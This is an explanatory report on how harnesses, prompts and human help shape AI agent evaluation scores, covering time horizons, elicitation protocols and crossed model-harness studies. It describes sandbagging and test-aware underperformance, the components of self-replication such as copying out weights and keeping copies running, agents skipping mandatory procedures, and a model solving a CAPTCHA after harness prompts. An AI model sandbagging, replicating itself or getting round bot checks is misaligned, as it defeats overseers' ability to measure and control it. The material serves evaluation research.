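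Small changes in how an animal handles a tool can affect how well it does on a task. In *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, Girndt, Meier and Call had 20 chimpanzees rake in food while avoiding a trap. According to Seed, Hanus and Call, the chimpanzees chose at chance in the first ten trials when they had to pick between two rakes already in position. When they had a single rake, 80% pulled from the correct side on the first trial.

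### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what a subject does on a particular occasion. A student may do well in an exam by cheating, without having the ability it tests, or may have the ability but panic and do badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms without relying on human psychology. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

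They argue that AI researchers usually apply the distinction in only one direction, questioning a model's successes but not its failures. They call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which affect performance without being part of the competence.

Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and having it answer 1 or 2. They can also skip the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to make an explicit judgment about grammar. Limits on computation can similarly lower performance. A model that has to answer immediately may fail a problem it solves when it can write out intermediate steps.

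Researchers can disagree about what counts as auxiliary. Models did well on puzzles in which they had to continue a pattern of letters, but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

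If evaluators can call any difficulty auxiliary, no failure will count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question, so the answer depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. Keeping track of findings over several hours is auxiliary to recognising a software flaw, but not to taking over a company network unaided, because an attacker's agent would have to do it too.

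### Friction between model and harness

*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon, June 2026) describes an "intent-execution gap" between model and harness. The harness may do something other than what the model intended, or give the model a misleading account of what happened. The table combines examples from this paper and METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines.

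| Source of friction | What goes wrong | What a reviewer may wrongly conclude | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit format | The model means to change one line, but the harness changes every matching line | The model writes faulty code | Reject ambiguous edits and show exactly what changed |
| Truncated output | The harness cuts off the error message at the end of a long output | The model ignores errors | Cut the middle and keep both ends |
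| Short time limit | The run stops while the agent is still making progress | The model cannot finish the task | Raise the limit, and report unfinished runs separately |
| Lost context | The harness drops an early finding from the model's input | The model forgets what it has learned | Let the agent save notes and reread them |
| Refusal | The model declines the task on ethical grounds | The model lacks the skill | Test a version without safeguards |

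METR recommends treating failures differently according to how easily an evaluator could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoff" failures have a fix that would help on one task but might hurt performance on another.

A failure caused by lost context can belong to any of these categories. It is spurious if a bug deleted the task description, and a tradeoff if a summary left out an important detail. If the information is still in the model's input and the model fails to use it, METR counts the failure as real. METR described its scheme as informed guesswork that it had not confirmed by experiment.

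Gupta and colleagues built a simple harness to reduce friction. It shows the model the exact changes after each edit, keeps the beginning and end of long outputs, and returns partial output when a command times out. They also adapted it to different model families. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files but better when the researchers split it into separate tools with the same functions. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls encouraged them to check their assumptions, but the same instruction often led Gemini and Grok to make empty calls until they reached the target.

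The researchers compared their results with published scores for 66 combinations of model and benchmark, covering software repair and command-line work. In 44 cases the published score fell within their 95% confidence interval, and in 17 their harness scored higher. It scored lower in the other five, four of which were on SWE-Bench Pro, where the public test environments contain later versions of the code, including the repairs. This leak can raise a model's score by up to 6.9%, so some published scores may have been too high.

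The 61 matches are good evidence that a simple harness can bring out the published level of performance without task-specific tuning. They don't show how many points each repair added, because the results were compared with published scores, not with the same harness's scores before the repairs. Removing memory and time limits raised success rates on Terminal-Bench-2, a command-line benchmark, by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points.

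Friction can also hide differences between models. Gupta and colleagues note that a stronger and a weaker model can score about the same in a badly matched harness. The models on ComtradeBench tied because the harness made the decisions for them, but two models could also tie because the same obstacle stops both. An evaluator who sees only the scores cannot tell which of these caused a tie.

### Why an ablation is ambiguous

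Friction also makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose the agent in the freight company range succeeds in 80% of runs with the macro "move to this host", but in only 20% after the evaluator removes the macro and leaves a shell. The drop could have happened because the macro was choosing the way into the server, which is the difficult part, or because the model can find a way in but fails runs because of badly formed commands and pages of raw output, which the macro had prevented.

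To separate the two causes, the evaluator needs a third condition, in which a new tool is as convenient as the macro but doesn't choose the method of attack. It would still take one call and return a short result, but the model would have to name the method, and the tool would try only that one. If the agent succeeded in 70% of runs with this tool, most of the original drop would be due to the awkward shell, while a 25% success rate would mean most of it was due to losing the macro's choice of method.

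Völter and Call used a similar control in their maze. For some apes, they replaced the visible barriers with coloured markers that were just as noticeable and reliable but did not show how the traps blocked the food. These apes could use their fingers, yet they did about as badly as the apes that had to use a stick but could see the barriers. Since the markers still showed where the traps were, the result suggests the apes needed to see how the traps worked.

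Other parts of a harness would need different replacements.

| Part removed | What the replacement still does | What the model now has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan at the start | Runs a scan on one call and returns a tidy list | Decide when and where to scan |
| Planner that recommends targets | Keeps an up-to-date table of machines and findings | Choose the next target |
| Memory that supplies a password when it becomes relevant | Stores every finding in searchable form | Remember to look, and recognise which password matters |

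Making a tool easier to use can also change the information the agent gets. A tool that accepts only six named methods narrows the agent's search, and a tidy list of machines may leave out an important clue. The replacement tool may also be awkward in a new way. To check this, the evaluator can tell the agent which method works and ask it to carry out that step with the new tool. If the agent still fails, the problem is probably still the tool.

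### AISI's elicitation protocol

Evaluators need a systematic way to find and remove friction without tailoring the harness to the test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist that the institute uses. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. In the order in which an evaluator would probably use them, the main steps are:

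1. Establish a baseline, so that there is a score to compare improvements with.
2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment will use.
3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Keep the tasks used for improving the harness separate from those used for the final score.
5. Find and fix egregious failures, and check that the agent has suitable tools and uses them properly.
6. Try the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step.
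7. Report the results in a consistent format, including changes that did not help.

NAAIMES gives more detail on the fourth step and refers evaluators to AISI's protocol. It suggests exploring by hand with two to five tasks, then using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. No task should appear in more than one set, and evaluators should not look at the final tasks during tuning. They should also record each change, why they made it and its effect.

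NAAIMES also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean the company running the model has served a degraded version, such as one with a compression setting that reduces its abilities.

An evaluator cannot split a single cyber range this way, because its stages all belong to one problem. The practical alternative is to tune the harness on other ranges and use the new range only for the final score.

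Some spurious failures will still appear in the final runs. METR allows evaluators to fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Rerunning is the safest choice, because counting the run as a success assumes that the agent would have completed the rest of the task. Evaluators should also read successful runs as closely as failed ones. Otherwise they will find reasons to raise the score but miss the leaked answers and faulty checks that should lower it.

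### How much a failure shows

Even in a good harness, a few failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do something. The formula for independent attempts also gives the highest success rate, p, that is still compatible with ten failures in ten runs. At the one-sided 95% level, it is the value that makes the chance of ten failures 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

An evaluator who sees no success in ten runs cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 runs without a success, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299.

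These limits apply only to the model in that harness. If the harness cuts off the one line of output the agent needs, 299 runs may all fail for the same reason, and the result is almost no evidence of how the model would do with the line restored.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail the same evaluation. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a model without it would always fail. If friction would make a capable model fail 40% of the time, a failure reduces the 50% to

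(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%.

If a better harness reduced the 40% to 5%, the same failure would leave only about a 5% chance that the model has the ability. Evaluators can estimate the effect of friction by giving the agent an easier task with the same tools, equally long outputs and about as many steps. If the agent reliably completes that task but fails the harder one, the interface is less likely to be the cause of the failure.

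### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to fail particular tests while keeping most of the relevant abilities. METR gave this possibility as one reason for outside evaluators to actively try to elicit a model's abilities. Or the model might behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. NAAIMES warns that a model may do this without mentioning it, so an evaluator cannot rule it out by searching the model's written reasoning.

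Removing friction may do nothing to prevent sandbagging, and more runs may only produce more deliberate failures. Researchers can still test whether their elicitation methods would uncover a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* does this with models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they can measure how much of it each method recovers without the password. A method that fails on these models is inadequate, but one that succeeds might still fail on a model that hides its abilities differently.

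## Autonomy evaluations and who performed each step

Autonomy evaluations involve long runs, which give the harness and its operators more chances to step in. An agent that works for many hours may fill its context window, stop too early, lose a connection or get stuck. In each case, the harness or an operator, rather than the model, may keep the run going.

### What the evaluations ask agents to do

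Most autonomy evaluations use software and research tasks, such as debugging a large program or training a small model, because a program can check the result. Others test whether an agent could acquire money or computing power, or copy itself to other machines and keep the copies running. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR considered two corresponding risks: the automation of AI research, and "rogue replication", in which an AI spreads outside human control. METR judged the model a low-risk step for both, partly because it came with no risky change in affordances.

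Suppose the freight company asks an agent to double the speed of its route-planning program over a weekend. The agent might get several kinds of help:

- External memory: the harness keeps a notes file and shows it to the model again after older text has dropped out of the input.
- A plan from the developer: the instructions tell the agent to time each function, rewrite the slowest one and test the result.
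- Continuation prompts: when the model says it has finished, the harness automatically replies "continue".
- Prepared accounts: an engineer has already rented a test server and given the agent the login.
- Human rescue: the server crashes on Saturday night, and the engineer restarts it.

On Monday the program runs twice as fast. It would look exactly the same if the model had needed none of this help.

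### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and affordances as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
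2. METR tries the model on a small development set, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes spurious failures.
3. The agent attempts each task in a separate, larger set six times, within limits on tokens and time.
4. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the length of the task.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

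An agent's horizon describes the difficulty of the task, so an agent with a four-hour horizon has not necessarily worked alone for four hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Their success rate also varies between tasks of that length instead of being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

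The estimates and their uncertainty both rose quickly during 2026. METR gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in a January note on the method's limits, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
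| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The rows are not strictly comparable because METR revised its methods between them. In March, METR reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The intervals are wide mainly because the suite had few tasks that the newest models could not do. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the suite that METR released in January had measured human times. METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

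METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

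Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

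None of these corrections separates the model from its harness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the horizon for an agent rather than for a model alone, and METR chooses a harness separately for each model.

### The same models in different harnesses

METR (2026) tested how much that choice matters. Its two usual harnesses are ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models.

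The researcher resampled the results many times and counted how often each harness did better. Two equally good harnesses would each do better in about 50% of the samples. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

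On CORE-Bench, moving Opus 4.5 into Claude Code raised its score from 42% to 78%. How much a harness helps evidently depends on the task and on which harness it replaces. METR's test also had limited power to detect moderate differences. The researcher thought small changes to the two companies' harnesses, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might have improved their results.

The transcripts (the full records of the runs) show effects that don't appear in the averages. Claude Code told the model to keep a to-do list. In one run Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. People normally use both harnesses interactively.

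An older comparison found much larger differences. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 75 past contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7% of them with the AIDE harness, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE's developers had built it for this kind of work. It stores a tree of candidate solutions and uses fixed rules to choose which one the model should repair or improve next. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger o1-preview in AIDE raised the result to 16.9%. That gain of 8.2 percentage points is about the same as the 7.9-point difference between GPT-4o's worst and best harnesses.

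Harness builders kept improving on this. In 2025 Microsoft's R&D-Agent raised o1-preview's score to 22.4%. ML-Master reached 29.3%, but it used a different model, DeepSeek-R1, so that result doesn't separate the harness's effect from the model's. METR's results suggest that newer models may need less support from a harness, since Opus 4.5 performed about as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code. But METR compared only harnesses that already worked well, whereas MLAB evidently did not suit GPT-4o.

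### Self-replication, one component at a time

To test self-replication without releasing an agent, AISI divided it into four components: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the system that stores them, installing the model on other machines, and keeping it running there. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) covers these components with 20 families of tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families and on the hardest versions of 9. Models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They struggled with the identity checks that some services require and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

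When evaluators test the components separately, they have to supply whatever the earlier ones would have produced. To test whether an agent can copy out weights, they must give it some access to the system that holds them. To test whether it can install a model, they must provide the weights and a machine to put them on, and to test whether it can keep a copy running, they must provide the copy. Tests of obtaining resources need services for the agent to deal with, along with any starting money or accounts. An agent that succeeds on every component might therefore still be unable to get from one to the next.

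The scores also reflect the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only about 7% of the time on each attempt would score about 50%. An agent that had to complete several components without retries, and whose failures might alert someone, would have far worse odds than these scores suggest.

These results are for early-2025 models. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on its self-replication evaluations at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. Newer tests should report identity checks separately, because a human accomplice could pass one in minutes. An evaluator who supplies a verified account is testing an agent with such an accomplice. That may well be the more realistic threat, but it is different from an agent acting alone.

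### Removing each kind of help

Each kind of help has its own control. For the weekend task, they would be as follows.

| Help | Control | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| External memory | An empty notes file; separately, notes shuffled between runs of different tasks | The agent relied on what the notes contained |
| The developer's plan | A generic instruction of similar length, such as "plan your work, carry it out and check it" | The plan supplied part of the strategy |
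| Continuation prompts | The run ends when the model stops | The model could do the work but would have stopped too soon |
| Prepared accounts | The agent has to obtain its own server | The account replaced a difficult stage |
| Human rescue | No help, or a log of every intervention with the results before and after | The person supplied something the agent lacked |

Memory needs two controls, an empty file and a file of shuffled notes. Emptying the file removes the information, but it also gives the agent less text to read and perhaps less reason to write things down. Shuffled notes keep the format and length but contain nothing useful. They can also mislead, so an agent that does worse with shuffled notes than with none may be following the misleading notes. Both controls should replace only the notes from before the run. If the evaluator also stops the agent from writing new ones, the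 test instead measures how much the model can hold in its input.

One of the two types of continuation prompt lets a model resume after a technical interruption, and removing it would make the model look less capable than it is. In *Finding the Right Fit* (October 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues ran the same models and tasks in several harnesses and compared the transcripts. When a limit on output length cut off a reply, the openJiuwen harness prompted the model to continue, while the PI harness ended the run. openJiuwen sent this prompt in 100 runs, and 48 of those went on to score above zero.

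The other type of prompt overrides the model's decision to stop. In openJiuwen, a message to "continue working on the original task" appeared in 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 120 tasks on one benchmark. Only one of those 9 was a task that the model completed in openJiuwen but failed in both PI and a third harness. Another prompt asked the model to re-check every requirement before finishing. It appeared in 54 of 63 tasks that Kimi K3 attempted on a different benchmark, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that the researchers read. An evaluator testing autonomy should remove these two prompts and keep the one that resumes an interrupted reply.

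Human help is the hardest to measure, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly, and some of those runs would have recovered anyway. Suppose 8 of 20 agents finish the weekend task alone, an engineer helps the other 12, and 9 of those then finish. The evaluator should report both the unaided rate of 40% and the assisted rate of 85%. To measure the effect of the help, the evaluator could have the engineer flag each moment when help seems necessary, then toss a coin to decide whether to give it. The log should include what the engineer knew and typed, because restarting a server contributes much less than pointing out the slow function.

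Evaluators can also measure the human's time instead of trying to eliminate human help. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, gave people eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training program with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Because the pilot assigned the models at random, the comparison shows how much time a better model saves the person using it. It does not show how well a model or a person would do alone.

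### Labelling each step

Removing help requires new runs, but evaluators can learn a good deal from the transcripts they already have. Transcript attribution means labelling each consequential step by who started or performed it. A step is consequential if a different choice there could plausibly have changed the outcome. Li and colleagues distinguish steps the model initiates, steps it takes after a message from the harness, and steps the harness performs. Autonomy evaluations need a fourth label for anything a person supplies.

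| Step in the weekend task | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent times each function and finds the slowest | Prompted, because the developer's plan told it to |
| The agent notices that its faster version sends a lorry down a closed road, and repairs it | Initiated by the model |
| The notes reappear after old text has dropped out of the input | Performed by the harness |
| The server comes back after the crash | Supplied by a person |
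| After an automatic "continue", the agent finds a second slow function | Prompted |

The labels sort steps much as Anthropic's phase-by-phase comparison sorted the stages of a network attack, but in more detail. The last row is debatable because the harness prompted the agent to continue but did not specify where to look. A careful reviewer would record the decision to continue as prompted and the choice of function as the model's own.

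Li and colleagues coded 192 failure signals, such as error messages, in ten pairs of runs. Each pair used the same model on the same task in two different harnesses. The model initiated the response to 180 of the signals. Most often it diagnosed the problem or wrote a targeted repair, and this fixed the fault in 116 of 133 cases. The model responded this way to 81% of signals in runs that passed, compared with 56% in runs that failed. This is good evidence that these models do their own troubleshooting, although ten pairs from one benchmark are a small sample.

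In the same study, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, in three harnesses. Each time, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent its standard message to continue, and the model then solved the audio version of the test with speech-recognition software and completed the task. The model presumably had the skill in all three runs but used it only after these messages. The third run is therefore more useful for measuring capability, and the other two for measuring what the agent does unprompted.

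Reading every transcript by hand is impractical when an evaluation produces thousands. AISI's open-source framework Inspect, which METR also uses, records the messages and tool calls of each run. A companion tool, Inspect Scout, can search these records for fixed text patterns or ask a language model a question about each one. A pattern search can reliably find automatic "continue" messages, since the harness always uses the same words. Deciding whether the evaluated model's next step was its own or prompted by the harness takes judgment, so people should check a sample of the language model's labels, as reviewers already do when they search transcripts for cheating.

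Attribution can also reveal when an agent reached a correct result in the wrong way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". They examined agents on work involving payments, personal data and company rules, and disqualified any success that broke the required procedure. According to Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, between 27% and 78% of reported successes were corrupt. However, an agent that skips a mandatory check may still have been able to do it, and someone using an agent for an attack would probably not care that the check was skipped.

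Sediqin and colleagues' own method bears more directly on capability because it traces where each value in a correct answer came from. The value may have appeared in the output of a command the agent ran, in its input, in text the agent typed by hand, or nowhere in the transcript. A correct number that the agent typed without computing is suspicious unless the task allows a direct answer. The researchers also checked whether the benchmark's own grader reproduces the score, whether the agent's claim of success is true, and whether the result holds over five runs. Of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, only 19 cleared all four checks.

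The other 65 are not necessarily fraudulent. An agent that really solves a task three times in five fails the stability check, and a score also fails if its grader cannot be re-run. The tracing can also miss a fabrication, because an agent that writes an invented number into a program and runs it will appear to have computed the number.

### Restarting from a saved state

A label that records who performed a step doesn't show what would have happened if the harness or the person had acted differently. In another of Li and colleagues' pairs, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and in both runs it issued a command that would never finish on its own. In openJiuwen, a time limit stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error, and the model worked out the cause and finished the task. PI had no such limit, so the model received no further output and the run ended at the deadline.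 The recovery in openJiuwen is correctly labeled "initiated by the model", but it could not have happened without the time limit. Because PI lacked that limit, the failure there is not evidence that Kimi could not recover.

The model's written reasoning doesn't establish who performed each step either. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed its answer to match. An agent might likewise give sensible reasons for choosing a function to rewrite when a line in the developer's plan had actually influenced the choice. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the reverse problem with their audit, which examines behaviour and so misses an agent that reaches a correct result through faulty reasoning.

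To find the cause, an evaluator can restart the run from a saved state with one element changed. For the weekend task, the procedure would be:

1. Save the files, running programs, message history, notes and remaining budget just before the step in question.
2. Restart from that point many times without changing anything, to find out how often the agent succeeds from there.
3. Restart equally often with one change, such as a notes file that lacks the entry about the slow function.
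4. Compare the two success rates.

If s is the saved state and x the element in question, its effect is

Δ = P(success | s, with x) − P(success | s, without x).

The unchanged restarts are essential because a model can act differently each time, and the original run is only one sample. Suppose the agent finishes in 16 of 20 restarts with the entry and 8 of 20 without it. The effect is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 12 to 68. Twenty restarts per condition can therefore detect decisive help but would miss a modest effect. The 40 restarts take much less compute than 40 complete runs because each begins partway through.

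Restoring the state exactly can be difficult. The evaluator cannot return an outside website to its earlier state, and some companies do not release a model's full reasoning, so the restarted model may lack some of its earlier reasoning. The evaluator must also restart from a point before the element being changed appears in the record. If the agent has already written "as the notes say, the slow function is the distance table", deleting the notes leaves that information in the record, and the evaluator has to restart from an earlier point.

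A result of no effect can also be misleading. If both the notes and an old log file mention the slow function, removing either mention may leave the score unchanged because the agent uses the other. Removing each separately and then both together would reveal this. The result also applies only to the chosen state. An entry that makes no difference on Sunday evening, when the agent has nearly finished, might have saved it six hours on Friday night.

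## Crossing models with harnesses to divide the credit

Restarting a run from a saved state shows what one element of a harness did for one model at one moment, but not whether another model would have needed it. With Incalmo's macros, Sonnet 4 compromised 37 of 40 networks instead of 3, but a model that could already compromise most of the networks without them would have gained little. To measure how much a harness's effect depends on the model, evaluators can use a factorial design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks.

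### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator tests a weaker and a stronger model on the freight company range, each with a bare shell and with macros, and gets these success rates.

| | Shell only | With macros | Gain from the macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Stronger model | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Gain from the stronger model | 35 points | 10 points | |

The main effect of the harness is its average effect across the two models, (55 + 30) / 2 = 42.5 percentage points. The main effect of the model is (35 + 10) / 2 = 22.5 points. The interaction is the harness's effect on the stronger model minus its effect on the weaker one, 30 − 55 = −25 points. A negative interaction suggests that the macros partly provide abilities the stronger model already has. A positive interaction would mean that the stronger model gained more from the macros than the weaker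 one did.

The strongest pairing beats the weakest by 65 points. The model's share of that gain depends on which change comes first. If the evaluator upgrades the model first, the model gets 35 points and the macros get the remaining 30. If the macros come first, they get 55 and the model gets 10. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, averages the two, giving 22.5 points to the model and 42.5 to the harness. With two factors, these shares equal the main effects. With three, such as the model, the macros and a planner, the evaluator has to test eight combinations and average over six orders.

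The shares also depend on the starting point. Suppose the evaluator replaces the bare shell with a better basic harness that has tidy output and searchable notes, and the weaker model now scores 40% in it and the stronger one 65%. The best pairing still scores 70%, so the rise is now only 30 points. The model gets (25 + 10) / 2 = 17.5 of them and the macros get (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5. The model's share has gone from 35% to 58%, although neither the models nor the macros have changed. A model's share of the credit can therefore be interpreted only relative to the weaker model and the plainer harness that the evaluator chose for comparison.

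Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose macros raise one model's success rate from 50% to 80% and another's from 90% to 98%. The second model gains only 8 percentage points to the first model's 30, but its odds of success rise more than fivefold, from 9 to 1 to 49 to 1, while the first model's odds quadruple. The interaction is therefore negative in percentage points and positive in odds, so researchers who use different scales can draw opposite conclusions from the same results about which model benefited more.

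### Larger grids and repeated runs

For larger grids, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the average score of model m in harness h on run σ as

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕσ.

Here μ is the average score over the whole grid, αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction, γₘₕ, is the pairing's average minus the sum of these three, and ε is the variation between repeated runs of the same pairing.

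*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or reviewing expenses against a policy. The overall mean score was about 65.0 out of 100. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 across the harnesses, and the harness Goose averaged 62.5 across the models. If the model and harness effects simply added up, Qwen in Goose would have scored 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3. It scored 25.9, and γ captures this gap of about 24 points. *Harness-Bench* attributes the low score to Qwen choosing the wrong tools and then failing to finish the work after it regained access.

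Yao and colleagues ran each combination once per task. With a single run, an evaluator cannot separate the interaction γ from the noise ε, so a small interaction may just be luck. A gap of 24 points over 274 tasks is too large to be luck, but most gaps in such studies are much smaller.

Squaring each term and adding up over the grid gives its share of the total variation. Wang and colleagues did this for five open-weight models in five harnesses, with three runs of 107 medical tasks. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. This figure has the same weakness as the Shapley shares, since adding one very weak model to the grid would raise the share credited to the model without changing the harnesses.

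### What crossed studies found

Crossed studies show that some harnesses suit some models better than others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Only three of the benchmarks had two usable harnesses, so the grid has large gaps. On one of these, a test of navigating websites, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in another, SeeAct. On the other two, a harness built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons. The team also discarded a harness after a search of the run records showed that its instructions contained examples from the benchmark. If the leak had gone unnoticed, it would have looked like a harness effect.

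The matched transcripts that Li and colleagues compared came from a larger grid, which contains a much bigger reversal. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the harness OpenHands and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Claude led by 8 percentage points in OpenHands and trailed by 30 in PI, an interaction of 38 points. This is an extreme case picked from a large grid with one scored run per task, so the true figure is probably smaller, but luck alone is unlikely to explain it. For four of the five models, the best harness also changed from one benchmark to another.

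*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested preregistered hypotheses by crossing five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The harnesses were the simple ReAct loop, one with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that wrote a plan before carrying it out. Each agent attempted each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times. The harness's effect differed significantly between models. It was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

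That 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, most of which involved Anthropic's models in the two more elaborate harnesses. Counting those attempts as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The ReAct harness also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gap reflects differences in tools as well as in how each harness organised the work.

In September 2026, Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, reported a test on private programming tasks that the models could not have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 80 tasks twice in Anthropic's own harness and twice in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 did the same in OpenAI's harness and in deepagents. The companies' own harnesses made no clear difference on average:

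- With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness did 1.25 points worse than deepagents (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +7.5).
- With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's harness did 1.25 points better (−4.4 to +6.9).

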